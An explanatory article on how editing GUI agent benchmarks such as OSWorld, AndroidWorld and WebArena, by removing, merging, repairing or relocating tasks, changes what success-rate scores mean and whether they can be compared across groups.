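# Removing and Merging Tasks in GUI Agent Benchmarks: Effects on the Comparability of Scores

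## What an agent benchmark score is and how test sets get edited

A GUI agent is an AI system that operates software through its graphical user interface by looking at the screen, then clicking, typing and scrolling. On desktops it is also called a computer-use agent. Researchers compare GUI agents on benchmarks, which are public collections of tasks such as exporting a spreadsheet or finding a product in an online shop. They usually report a single number, the percentage of tasks the agent completed.

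Research groups often edit a benchmark's tasks before running it. They drop tasks that will not run on their machines, combine tasks that look nearly the same, or fix tasks they believe are faulty. There are decent reasons for these edits, but groups tend to report the score under the benchmark's original name, next to scores from groups that edited the tasks differently or not at all. Two percentages reported under the same name may therefore not measure the same thing.

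### The parts of a task

A benchmark task consists of an instruction in ordinary language, a starting state and a checker. A script prepares the starting state inside a sandbox, meaning an isolated emulator, virtual machine or container where the agent cannot damage anything outside it. The checker, which can be a script, an AI model or a person, decides afterwards whether the agent completed the task.

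*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced 369 such tasks for desktop computers running Ubuntu, a version of Linux. In one example from the OSWorld documentation, the user wants to save the open web page to the desktop as a PDF, with the default filename and no margins. A setup script creates the starting state by launching Chrome in a virtual machine and opening a blog post about AI agents. The agent then receives a screenshot, a text description of the elements on the screen, or both, and replies with an action, such as a click at certain coordinates. A sensible agent would open the print dialog, choose PDF, remove the margins and save. This repeats until the agent outputs DONE, outputs FAIL because it considers the task infeasible, or runs out of steps (15 in the original experiments).

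The checker then fetches the file from one exact location on the virtual desktop, makes its own PDF from the same web address, and compares the two. The score doesn't depend on how the agent produced the file. A full pass on an OSWorld task earns 1 and a failure earns 0, though some checkers give partial credit.

Even this small task depends on a blog outside the virtual machine, which has to stay online at the same address and serve the page. The documentation marks the task as needing a proxy, because the site may ban the machine's IP address, and rates the likelihood of a change to the page as "medium". If the blog disappeared, every agent would score 0 regardless of its ability.

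The fixed starting state also has a weakness, because a script can pass tasks by repeating recorded actions. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recorded a leading model's successful runs on OSWorld and replayed the same clicks and keystrokes without looking at the screen. The replay script scored 71.1%, compared with 70.6% for the model itself.

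### The success rate and its denominator

The usual score is the success rate:

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{\text{tasks judged completed}}{\text{tasks counted}}$$

Researchers can choose how many of a benchmark's tasks to include in the denominator of a score. Eight of OSWorld's 369 tasks use Google Drive, and their setup can break when the machine's IP address changes. On the OSWorld page, the maintainers therefore accept scores on either 369 or 361 tasks and ask researchers to specify which they used. *ENVS* (2026), a paper on training agents for long tasks, counted only 300.

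Suppose an agent completes 180 tasks, all of which belong to the smallest of these sets. Its success rate is 48.8% out of 369 tasks, 49.9% out of 361, and 60.0% out of 300. The Google Drive decision changes the score by only about one point, but the larger cut raises it by about eleven, even though the agent completes the same tasks in each case.

### Five benchmarks and where they run

*Android in the Wild* (Rawles, Li and colleagues, 2023) is a dataset of 715,142 recorded demonstrations in which people operate emulated Android phones, covering 30,378 different instructions in five subsets. It includes no sandbox or checker, so anyone who wants to run an agent on its instructions has to supply both. The agent then uses the apps and shopping sites as they are that day.

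*AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) is a self-contained benchmark of 116 tasks across 20 apps. It fixes the version of every app, uses apps that need no login, and resets the phone's clock to the same moment in October 2023 before each task. Each task is a template with blanks that the software fills with random values such as names and dates.

OSWorld belongs mostly to this self-contained group. D'Oro and colleagues rate it as fully sandboxed, meaning free of external dependencies, but Epoch AI, a research group that inspected every OSWorld task, found that about 10% rely on live data from the internet. Epoch AI's description is more accurate, as the blog post in the PDF task shows.

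*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tests web browsing on its own working copies of a shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a store-management system, so that no task depends on a live website. It has 812 tasks made from 241 templates. *WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) instead uses 643 tasks on 15 live websites, including Amazon and Booking, and people or the model GPT-4V judge the results. He, Yao and colleagues considered the reference answers complete and stable even in the short term for only 22.3% of those tasks.

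Changes to live websites can shift an agent's score within days. In *DigiRL*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a phone agent on shopping tasks with data from 1 to 3 June, then froze it and tested it from 7 to 11 June. Its performance gradually fell, which they attributed to changes in the websites and apps. A live benchmark can therefore change even if nobody edits its task list.

### How researchers edit a test set

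The simplest way to edit a test set is to remove tasks. *ENVS* started with a 368-task copy of OSWorld and removed 13 tasks that failed a test of whether the sandbox resets reliably. It then removed 55 browser tasks that need things like a logged-in social media account or a service locked to one region. This is reasonable, since an agent isn't at fault for lacking an account it was never given. *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (2024) left out Android in the Wild's app-installation tasks for safety, because they require credit card information. Removals seldom affect all types of task equally, though. The tasks *ENVS* removed came mainly from Chrome and from work across several apps, so the remaining 300 involve less web use than the original set.

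Merging deals with near-duplicates, tasks that differ only in wording or in a detail such as a product name. For example, Android in the Wild has one instruction to add a JBL speaker to the cart at Best Buy and another to add an Acer laptop at Target. If a test set contains dozens of such tasks, the average counts the same skill dozens of times. *OS-MAP* (2025), a benchmark that borrowed 255 tasks from OSWorld, kept only one or two tasks from each group of templated spreadsheet operations.

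A repair changes a task's instruction, setup or checker but keeps the task, so the benchmark still tests that skill. In July 2025 OSWorld's maintainers released a large batch of repairs called OSWorld-Verified. According to Epoch AI, the release altered most of the instructions and checkers, and the team has since changed about another 10% of the instructions. Repairs are easy to miss because the number of tasks stays the same, so two scores out of 369 can come from different versions of the test. If the old errors made tasks harder, newer agents tested on the repaired version will seem to have improved more over older agents than they have.

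Replacement swaps a task for another that is supposed to test something similar. It makes sense when the original has stopped working but the skill still matters. Bai and colleagues did something between removal and replacement with the shopping tasks in Android in the Wild. They excluded Amazon, and actions such as adding an item to the cart, because these kept triggering CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. They also adapted the tasks to make them easy for their AI checker to judge. The new set covers five shops and three operations: opening the site, searching it, and selecting a result. Its easiest tasks only require going to a shop's home page, which seems less demanding than filling a cart.

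These four edits together make up curation. The full set is the benchmark as published, and the curated set is what remains after curation.

Researchers also sample tasks to save money and computing time, not because they have found fault with the tasks left out. *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* drew 120 Android in the Wild tasks at random, 40 from each of three subsets. Bai and colleagues, citing their budget, used the first 96 test tasks of the general subset. The score on a random sample estimates the score on the subset it came from, with a calculable error. The score on the first 96 tasks does the same only if the order of tasks in the file is unrelated to their difficulty.

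Test sets that share the name Android in the Wild can contain different tasks. *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* tested agents on tasks with Google's own apps. Bai and colleagues excluded those tasks because they need an active Google account, and running many emulators in parallel can raise security flags.

### Four kinds of task that are easy to confuse

Whether an edit is justified depends on why agents fail the task. Every failure appears as a zero in a table of results, but it can have any of four different causes.

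An unexecutable task is one that no agent could complete in the given sandbox. In describing how they collected Android in the Wild, Rawles and colleagues give the example of "turn on flashlight" on an emulator, which has no flashlight. A task that is unexecutable in one sandbox may be executable in another. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026), which tested a phone agent on AndroidWorld, found that its cloud emulators could not support tasks involving text messages or the camera. It ran those tasks on the standard AndroidWorld emulator, where they work, so it did not need to remove them.

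Other tasks are impossible by design. WebArena contains the request "Tell me the contact number of OneStopShop", but the shop's website lists no such number, and the correct response is to say so. OSWorld has 30 such tasks, 8.1% of the full set, for which the agent must output FAIL. An agent that immediately gave up on every task would therefore score 8.1%, compared with 12.24% for the best agent in the original 2024 paper. *OS-MAP* dropped the tasks marked infeasible, on the grounds that their descriptions were ambiguous or their solutions indirect and open-ended. Its example is a request to convert a PowerPoint presentation to video and play it in the VLC media player. The objection has some merit, because if a roundabout method does exist, a checker that accepts only FAIL will mark an agent that finds it as wrong. But without any of these tasks, the benchmark no longer tests whether an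 agent can admit that something cannot be done.

A checker can give the wrong verdict on a task that the agent is able to do. One OSWorld instruction asks for rental cars at Boston's airport from the 10th to the 11th of next month. It mentions no time of day, but Epoch AI found that the checker requires noon for both dates. A checker can also pass work that it should fail. In a task about zooming out of a spreadsheet, the checker accepts any lower zoom level, even one too small to read. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of OSWorld's tasks have serious errors of some kind.

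A difficult task belongs in the test as long as it works. In one of OSWorld's longest tasks, the agent has to mark students' multiple-choice English exams against an answer key and enter the detailed scores in a spreadsheet. This takes 104 steps, compared with a median of six for OSWorld tasks. Every agent in the comparison may well fail it every time, but that doesn't make the task faulty.

When people fail a task, it does not necessarily mean the task is broken. *WebATLAS* (2025), a paper on web agents, tested on WebArena-Lite, a quality-controlled subset of 165 tasks. It justified the smaller set by stating that many WebArena tasks cannot be performed, since humans completed only 78% of them. That figure comes from Zhou and colleagues, who had five graduate students attempt 170 of the 812 tasks. Half of the failures came from misread requests, incomplete answers or unfinished actions,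 such as giving a travel distance when the question asked for a travel time. In the other half, the students missed the goal of the task entirely. Some WebArena tasks may well be broken, but the 78% figure is not evidence of this because the failures came from the students' mistakes.

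## Testing whether a task can run

An agent's repeated failure is no better evidence that a task is broken than the students' mistakes on WebArena. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) addresses this problem in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. In an archive of 639 scored tasks, 125 had no honest pass. All 125 went through a separate validity screen because the pass rate could not distinguish hard tasks from faulty ones.

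Two AndroidWorld tasks in *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* show that such zeros can have different causes. The study's phone agent, made by the company Minitap, scored 0 out of 24 on both. In one task, which involves a paused stopwatch, the official checker looks for two screen elements labelled "Stopwatch", but the clock app on Minitap's cloud emulators has only one, so no agent could have passed there. In the other, the agent copies expenses from a text file into an expense app. The file marks the right expenses by adding "Reimbursable" to their notes, but the checker requires the notes without that word, so an agent that copied a note as written always failed. After Minitap gave its agent a rule that such markers are not part of the record, the agent passed the task in all three of its final runs. The task's wording may be unfair, but the task can run, and removing every task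 with a zero would have removed it along with the stopwatch task.

Researchers also have an incentive to judge tasks impossible, because dropping the tasks their agent fails raises its score. According to *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026), many of the 55 WebVoyager tasks that the company Browser Use excluded as "impossible" were difficult but possible.

### A procedure for deciding

To call a task unexecutable, a researcher needs evidence of an obstacle that would stop any agent, and the best way to find one is to try the task without an agent. The researcher must first set aside tasks that are impossible by design, or this check will remove them all. To test those tasks in OSWorld, the researcher should confirm that the checker passes an agent that outputs FAIL and rejects one that outputs DONE.

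For the remaining tasks, the reviewer replays a known solution in the same sandbox the agents will use, then runs the checker on the result. If the result passes, the task can run there and the checker accepts at least one correct result. If it fails, the cause may be missing software, a setup script that crashes or a checker that is too strict.

A failed replay doesn't show that a task is impossible, because there may be another way to do it. In *What Counts as the Same Task?*, Shahriyar, Barton and colleagues (2026) built 16 small simulated tasks, such as making a payment, each with a main route and an approved backup route. They made six versions of each task, all small enough for a computer to search exhaustively. Replaying the main route failed on 48 of the 96 versions, but the backup route still worked on 32 of those. The researchers broke the main route on purpose, so two-thirds is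 not a rate to expect elsewhere. Recorded clicks on a real screen can also fail when the task is still possible, since a new banner can push a button away from its old coordinates. The replay also succeeded on 16 versions in which the researchers had widened what counted as success, so a successful replay cannot show that the task is still the same.

When a replay fails, or when no recorded solution exists, a person should attempt the task by whatever route they choose. If they also fail, they should identify the specific obstacle, such as a login page or a missing file. For *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a successor to OSWorld with 108 much longer tasks, XLANG Lab had two people independently complete each task from start to finish. They revised tasks when the two disagreed and removed those that remained infeasible or ambiguous. This is slow, since the median task takes a person about 1.6 hours,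 but it would be much faster on the original OSWorld, where the median is roughly two minutes.

Next, the reviewer starts the task, does nothing, and runs the checker again, which should now report a failure. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes an evaluation that counted an agent as successful for returning nothing, although the agent could not look up information or interpret ticket rules. If the checker passes an untouched sandbox, the reviewer learns nothing from its earlier pass on the known solution.

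The reviewer should then repeat the test from a clean start and on different days. *STAGE-Claw* (2026), a benchmark of tasks with files, calendars and email, has a validation agent rebuild each environment twice and compare the results. This catches setup scripts that produce a different starting state each time. AndroidWorld has a script like this, which creates contacts by tapping Save after a fixed one-second delay. The tap can come too early if the form is still sliding into place, and a reviewer who tried the task only once might miss the problem.

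Two rebuilds on the same afternoon won't reveal that a website blocks visitors intermittently or that a date in a task is about to pass. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), which describes a benchmark of web research tasks called KNOWS, therefore promises to check 23 web addresses and 20 tasks by hand at regular intervals. The paper also promises to log any change to a task as a new version and keep the old ones. There is no established number of days after which a block counts as permanent, but a few attempts spread over a week or two seem like a reasonable minimum before removing a task for good.

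A second reviewer should judge the task again without seeing the first verdict, and preferably without knowing which tasks the group's own agent failed. This catches cases where the first reviewer misread the instructions or called a working task broken because the group's agent failed it.

Finally, the reviewers record the obstacle, the sandbox, the network and the date, and keep a screenshot. Without this record, nobody can check the decision later or restore the task once the obstacle has gone. Standard reason codes make the records easier to compare. *GUI-360°* (Mu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used five codes for tasks in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, including "needs another application" and "relies on a table, chart or other object that the document lacks". A language model assigned the codes to 79,075 candidate tasks and kept 75.3% of them. The model never tried to run the tasks, so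 its codes are predictions. Reviewers could sensibly use such codes to choose which tasks to test first, but they would still need to test them.

### Why tasks fail to run

Missing apps and hardware are the clearest reason a task can't run. According to *MemGUI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of phone tasks that require memory, the X, Facebook and Instagram apps are incompatible with Android emulators and need a physical phone. Sometimes an emulator has the wrong version of an app. Minitap's cloud emulators had a basic clock app, but AndroidWorld's checker for opening apps required Google's. They also had no Bluetooth, no telephone service and no way to set the date.

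Accounts and payments are different, because a researcher could often supply what is missing. *MobileBench-OL* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese phone apps, installed 80 apps on three physical phones and logged in with real, verified accounts. It used phones because emulators often crash or fail to support logins. The tasks that *ENVS* removed for needing a social media login could not run in its sandbox as configured, but they could probably have been fixed. Payment is harder to arrange safely, since an agent with a working credit card can spend money by mistake. Researchers who leave out purchases for this reason should cite safety rather than say that the tasks cannot run.

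CAPTCHAs and blocked networks can stop agents from completing tasks on live websites. *Back to Basics* (2026) tested web agents on Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 live-website tasks, and excluded any website where at least half of the attempts over two full runs ended with the agent reporting a CAPTCHA, an "access denied" page or a similar barrier. CAPTCHAs at a login or sign-up page did not count, since the task might not need an account. The rule removed nine websites, leaving 280 tasks. It is easy to repeat and avoids picking out individual failures, but it depends on reports from the agent being tested. A website might block a fast, automated visitor but admit a person. Having someone open the nine sites from the same network would show whether the network or the agent's behaviour was responsible.

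A website may also be blocked only in some places. In *WebFovea* (2026), a study of a web agent on 100 live-web tasks, the researchers could not reach 16 websites from their network. Some of those tasks may work for a group in another country, so two careful groups could remove different tasks and end up with different test sets.

Dates expire more predictably. A request to book a hotel for a weekend in 2024 stopped working after that weekend. *CAP* (2026), a benchmark of browser tasks that span several websites, uses relative periods instead of fixed dates in its instructions to prevent this. Relative dates can fail too. In two of AndroidWorld's calendar tasks, the agent must identify the next event, but the random generator can pick a time that has already passed on the phone's clock.

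Agents can sometimes still complete an outdated task. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), the paper that introduced Online-Mind2Web, reports that 47% of the tasks in its analysis were either invalid or had outdated reference solutions. Only the invalid tasks are necessarily impossible. If a website has moved a menu, the recorded clicks no longer work, but the task may still be possible. In *WebFovea*, 13 of the 100 tasks had a reference answer that no longer matched the website or used a different definition. An agent can complete those tasks and still score zero, so they need new reference answers rather than removal.

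Missing starting files can be hard to notice when an earlier task deleted them. Some AndroidWorld tasks clear the phone's storage, which also deletes the offline map in the navigation app OsmAnd. Later OsmAnd tasks on the same device then start without a map unless the agent downloads it again. About 55 of Minitap's 72 OsmAnd results on cloud emulators followed such a deletion. A reviewer who tests each task alone on a fresh phone will miss this problem, so it's worth running at least one test in the same order as the real evaluation.

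### An audit of 150 recorded failures

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (July 2026), Dong, Ma and colleagues checked how often a recorded failure was the agent's fault. They used public trajectories, which are step-by-step records of an agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots, instead of running agents themselves. All the trajectories had scored zero on one of five benchmarks: OSWorld, WebArena, VisualWebArena (web tasks that involve images), WorkArena (tasks in the business software ServiceNow) and AssistantBench (questions that require searching the open web).

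Dong and colleagues drew the 158 trajectories at random but spread them across agents and, for OSWorld, across types of application. They used eight to calibrate their labels and analysed the other 150. GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model each labelled every trajectory as a genuine agent failure, a correct result that the checker rejected, a broken task, or unclear. Two groups of people then independently labelled 104 of the trajectories without seeing the models' answers. These were all 74 on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the type of failure, plus 30 on which they agreed. Dong and colleagues kept the models' shared answer for the other 46.

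| Benchmark | Failures examined | Agent failed | Checker wrong | Task broken | Unclear |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OSWorld | 57 | 47 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 16 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| All | 150 | 122 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

Of the 150 failures, 23 (15.3%, 95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%) were wrong verdicts. Most of these were checker errors on tasks that ran properly, and only seven (4.7% of all failures) involved broken tasks. Removing every task with a wrong verdict as "unexecutable" would therefore mislabel most of them.

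One of the broken tasks, from OSWorld, was about the battery percentage. Linux keeps information about batteries and chargers in the folder `/sys/class/power_supply`. This folder is empty on OSWorld's virtual machine, which has no battery, so there is no percentage to show. Anyone can confirm this with a single command, which makes it very strong evidence that the task cannot be executed, however skilled the agent. The two broken OSWorld trajectories seem to come from this task, since Dong and colleagues describe only one task that the virtual machine could not support.

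The evidence from AssistantBench is weaker. One agent was looking for a place to eat when DuckDuckGo returned an error. It tried Google and met a CAPTCHA. That attempt could not succeed, but the same task might have worked the next day or from another network. Dong and colleagues looked only at recorded attempts, so they could not tell permanent obstacles from temporary ones, and some of the five "broken" AssistantBench tasks may be usable.

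The audit sampled only failures, so these percentages are not shares of all the tasks in a benchmark. Broken tasks are concentrated among failures because agents normally cannot pass them. If four of a benchmark's 100 tasks are broken, they make up 4 of the 50 failures (8%) of an agent that passes 50 tasks, but 4 of the 10 failures (40%) of an agent that passes 90. The audit also cannot show how often checkers pass work that they should fail. With 23 to 57 trajectories per benchmark, the differences between benchmarks are rough at best, and WorkArena may have wrong verdicts even though the audit found none among the 24 WorkArena failures it sampled.

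The reviewers' disagreements are a good reason to use more than one. On the 104 trajectories that all four labelled, Claude judged 7.7% of the verdicts wrong, one human group judged 20.2% wrong, and GPT-5.5 and the other human group each judged 13.5% wrong. These trajectories were harder than average, since they included every one on which the models had disagreed, but removal decisions matter most in such cases. When Dong and colleagues withheld the screenshots, GPT-5.5 changed 12 of its verdicts and Claude changed 13.

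### What researchers do in practice

Many groups remove whole apps without testing individual tasks. To build *ProBench*, a benchmark of more than 200 phone tasks, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) started with another benchmark's list of apps. They removed English apps that virtual devices cannot run and any apps that detect bots, which left 14 English and 20 Chinese apps. Removing whole apps saves a lot of work, and an app that won't start cannot support any tasks. But they ran the Chinese apps on a physical phone, and some of the English apps they dropped might have worked on it too.

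In *Improving Proficiency and Efficiency of Android GUI Agents via Self-Generating Tool Actions*, Lee, Jin and Lee (2026) removed tasks as a precaution. They tested DroidTool, a system that lets phone agents write their own software tools, on 119 tasks from the benchmark B-MoCA. They left out the Instagram and Walmart tasks "for stability", because remote servers control those apps. This is reasonable, because a change on the server could affect one agent's run and not another's. The comparison is fair because all the agents faced the same 119 tasks. But an unstable task may still be executable, and they do not report trying the excluded tasks and finding them impossible.

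The most thorough testing comes from outside GUI benchmarks. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *TerminalWorld*, turned recordings of people using a command line into tasks for agents. They put every task through three kinds of trial in fresh sandboxes:

- The reference solution must pass every check. If it doesn't, the checker is probably rejecting correct work.
- Doing nothing must fail every check, or agents could get credit for the starting state.
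- Incomplete versions of the solution must fail at least one check. This catches checkers that accept half-finished work, which the first two trials can miss.

Chu and colleagues started with 9,492 suitable recordings and built a working sandbox for 5,035 of them. Only 1,530 tasks remained in the benchmark after the trials. The reference solution had run without an error in all 5,035 sandboxes, so most of the tasks lost at the last stage were executable in the ordinary sense. The system discarded a task when it could not produce a checker that passed the trials within its computing budget. For 200 of the remaining tasks, people also checked each step of the reference solution by hand.

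This approach should also work fairly well on phones and desktops, although GUI solutions are more awkward to replay than commands. The partial trial could stop just before the final confirmation of a hotel booking, or edit a spreadsheet without saving the file.

Even well-tested tasks can fail before an agent starts. For each agent, Chu and colleagues report one score on all 200 hand-checked tasks and another that excludes tasks where the testing software crashed before the agent could make an attempt. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 62.5% with the agent program Terminus-2, or 64.8% without the crashes, and 45.0% with OpenHands, or 57.3% without the crashes. These figures imply about 7 crashes with Terminus-2 and 43 with OpenHands. The tasks were the same, so the crashes reflect how well the testing software and the agent program work together. The 43 tasks should therefore stay in the benchmark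 and be rerun once the software is fixed.

### Changing the sandbox instead

Researchers can keep a task that cannot run in one sandbox by moving it to another. Minitap kept all 116 AndroidWorld tasks this way in *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* Its cloud emulators could not run 26 of them. It moved 16 to physical Pixel 7 phones, 11 because they depend on the date and need a clock that researchers can set, and five because they need real Bluetooth. The other ten went to the standard AndroidWorld emulator. For its final evaluation, Minitap moved three more tasks to that emulator, including the impossible stopwatch task, after tests showed that it could support them. Minitap's agent then passed each of the 116 tasks at least once in three runs.

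In the same study, keeping only the cloud tasks would have lowered the score of an early version of the agent and slightly raised that of the final version. The early version averaged 79.4% on the 90 cloud tasks and 83.2% on all 116. The final version averaged 99.2% on its 87 cloud tasks and 98.0% overall. Because the direction of the error depended on the version, no fixed correction could have made up for the missing tasks.

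Other groups replace the troublesome apps or websites with copies they control. *OSWorld 2.0* runs its own versions of 31 web services, such as email and banking, partly to avoid page layout changes and bot blocking. *APPSim-Bench* (2026) uses simulated versions of 17 phone apps with data that researchers can set in advance. Using copies removes most of the causes of unexecutable tasks at once, but the agent is never tested on the real app. *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) similarly says that emulators and controlled sandboxes do not fully capture the account states, changing pages and business rules of real apps.

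Mixed environments create their own comparability problem. Minitap's cloud emulators ran Android 14, its phones Android 17 and the standard emulator Android 13. The cloud emulators keep the real date, so Minitap also had to reword 12 goals there to give a full date where AndroidWorld might say "tomorrow". That could make those tasks a little easier, because the agent no longer has to work out the date. Another team's score on the same 116 tasks, all run on the standard emulator, comes from somewhat different conditions. The problem is more serious in ProBench, where all the English tasks ran on an emulator and all the Chinese tasks on a phone. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 53.3% on the English tasks but only 36.9% overall. The gap might come from the language, the apps, the device, or a combination of these.

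For most purposes this still seems better than removing the tasks, because the skills they test stay in the score. Minitap handled much of the problem well. It lists its changes to the official setup and reports a separate score for each environment. To compare versions of its agent with parts removed, it uses only the cloud tasks, where every version faced the same conditions. But it ran each task in only one environment, so the early agent's scores of 93.8% on the phones and 79.4% on the cloud emulators come from different tasks and can't show whether phones are easier. Running a couple of dozen compatible tasks in both environments would give at least a rough answer.

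## Repairing tasks instead of removing them

Moving a task to another sandbox doesn't help when the checker is at fault, as it was in most of the wrong verdicts that Dong and colleagues found. Repairing the checker keeps such tasks in the benchmark, whereas removing them would discard otherwise working tests of an agent's skills because of a mistake in a script.

Repairing tasks also changes what a score means, even though the number of tasks stays the same. The same agent can score several points higher or lower on the repaired version.

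### The July 2025 revision of OSWorld

XLANG Lab, the group that maintains OSWorld, spent more than 400 hours checking the tasks before it released them in April 2024. Over the next 15 months, AI companies and other users reported about 300 problems. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how a team of about ten people spent roughly two months fixing them. Some problems, such as vague instructions, had been there from the start, while others appeared when websites changed.

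| Problem | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A website changed | The checker relied on the old structure of a page | The checker reads the web address instead |
| A website blocks agents | The ticket site SeatGeek turned away automated visitors | The task uses another ticket site, Ticketek |
| Dates ran out | A task asked for a booking in a period with no availability | The booking window grew from four months to eight or more |
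| The instruction was vague | An image task did not specify a file format | The instruction asks for a .png made with GIMP's built-in features |
| The checker was too strict | A dollar sign in a currency cell caused a failure | The checker ignores formatting that doesn't affect the content |
| The setup was unreliable | A script moved the cursor before the word processor had loaded | The script waits for the document to open |

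The team's policy was to change the checker first and edit the instruction only when "absolutely necessary", to keep old and new scores as close as possible. This order is sensible because changing the checker leaves the agent's request the same. Researchers who saved the results of old runs may be able to score them again with the new checker, but they would need new runs if the instruction changed.

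It is less clear how closely the team kept to this policy, since by Epoch AI's count the release also changed most of the instructions. Epoch AI may have counted small edits that XLANG Lab considered trivial. Checking XLANG Lab's published log of fixes could settle the question, but until someone does, it seems safer to assume that many agents received different instructions after the revision.

Some repairs also changed what a task tests or how it is scored. Moving a task from SeatGeek to Ticketek effectively replaces it, since the agent has to navigate a different website. The comparison of Word documents changed from pass or fail to a score between 0 and 1, so an agent could gain points without completing any more tasks.

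The revision also affected tasks that are impossible by design. In one task, agents had to customise the background in the code editor VS Code. XLANG Lab had marked this task as infeasible, but agents found an extension that could do it. Maintainers can repair such a task by accepting the workaround or by forbidding it in the instruction. If they accept it, the task no longer tests whether the agent can recognise an impossible request.

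Besides fixing errors, XLANG Lab wanted groups to run the same version of the test. It complained that most people who found a problem had no reason to report it, so each group gradually ended up with its own version. It also said that some groups modified tasks to get higher scores, but it named no group and gave no examples, so this is weak evidence of deliberate cheating. The differing task counts in published papers support the milder complaint that groups were running different tests.

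The lab responded by running the agents itself. For the relaunch, it tested a range of models on Amazon's cloud service with several step limits and started a leaderboard of verified results. To appear there, groups must let the lab run their code, although institutions the lab trusts can submit their own recorded runs. This requirement prevents private edits, at least for results on that leaderboard.

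### Scores before and after the revision

Several agents have scores on both versions. The earlier scores in the table below come from a comparison in *GTA1* (Savarese, Xiong and Li, 2025), a paper about an agent that considers several possible actions at each step. Most of the later scores come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results. The numbers in brackets are the maximum steps per task.

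| Agent | Original OSWorld | OSWorld-Verified | Change in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GTA1-7B with o3 | 45.2% (100) | 53.1% (100) | +7.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.0% (100) | 35.6% (100) | +7.6 |
| Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.4% (50) | 45.8% (50) | +4.4 |
| UI-TARS-72B-DPO | 24.6% (50) | 25.8% (50) | +1.2 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 26.9% (100) | 27.4% (100) | +0.5 |
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | 38.1% (200) | 30.5% (100) | −7.6 |

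All five agents with matching step limits scored higher after the revision, as one would expect if the old checkers had been rejecting correct work. But the gains vary too much for any single correction to convert old scores into new ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and UI-TARS-1.5-7B had nearly the same score on the original tasks, and then one gained 7.6 points and the other 0.5.

After the revision, OpenAI's agent also went from ten points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to five points behind. Its lower step limit probably explains little of this change, because the agent scored 31.3% on the revised tasks with 50 steps and 30.5% with 100. The software for running the models also changed. XLANG Lab wrote its own programs for both models, drawing on code from another of its projects, and these may have suited one model better than the other.

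Unreported step limits can badly distort a comparison. *ComputerRL* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists Claude 4 Sonnet at 30.7% on the original tasks and 43.9% on the revised ones, in a table that omits step limits. The official results for the revised tasks alone give the model 31.2% with 15 steps and 43.9% with 50, so a different limit could account for nearly all of the 13-point difference. The two versions of the paper's own agent, AutoGLM-OS, each scored just under one point lower on the revised tasks, falling from 48.1% to 47.3% and from 48.9% to 48.0%.

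At the same time, the maintainers moved to new machines, rebuilt the virtual machine, installed missing fonts and fixed slow loading. Agents also vary from run to run. UI-TARS-1.5-7B had a standard deviation of 2.2 points over two runs, much more than its half-point gain. In some cases the agent itself may be different. Savarese and colleagues list UI-TARS-1.5 as falling from 42.5% to 41.8%, but the official results give the 41.8% under the name UI-TARS-250705, which looks like a later version.

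These figures show that old and new scores are not interchangeable, but not how much of each change came from the repairs. The cleanest test would be to score one set of recorded runs with both the old and the new checkers, so that only the checkers could cause a difference. Measuring the effect of new instructions would still require fresh runs on the same machines.

### What Epoch AI found after the revision

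Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of tasks in the repaired benchmark have serious errors. One reviewer inspected every task, and another gave a second opinion on a random sample. Epoch AI based its percentages on how often the two agreed.

Some errors are plain mistakes. One task asks for a median price, and the stored answer is 24.93, but Epoch AI calculated 25.27. Another refers to an "IMDB Top 30 list" that the reviewers couldn't identify. In a third, a user complains that Chrome always opens a certain website and asks, "What should I do?" The checker requires the agent to change the settings, though explaining how to do so would also answer the question.

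Dong and colleagues' audit also used runs from OSWorld-Verified and found wrong verdicts that remained after the repairs. Most occurred because the checker didn't recognize a valid alternative solution, one of the main problems the revision was meant to fix. Nobody seems to have done the same audit on the original version, so there is no good estimate of how far the error rate fell.

The 10% or so of tasks that depend on live data can also break again. In one, the agent must find the cheapest hotel in New York for next weekend, and the checker looks for elements at exact positions in TripAdvisor's page code. If TripAdvisor rearranges the page, every agent will fail the task.

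Epoch AI's main objection was that XLANG Lab kept editing instructions after July 2025 without renaming the benchmark, because fixing broken tasks can look like progress by the agents. It called this practice "highly atypical" for a benchmark that isn't meant to be continually updated.

Repairing impossible tasks can raise an agent's score even if the agent hasn't improved. If errors make 36 of 361 tasks impossible and the maintainers fix them all, an agent that can do 70% of the repaired tasks gains about 25 passes, or 7 percentage points. If older agents were tested before the fix and newer agents afterwards, a chart of their scores would show those 7 points as improvement. The real effect is probably smaller, because some faulty checkers are too lenient, and fixing those lowers scores.

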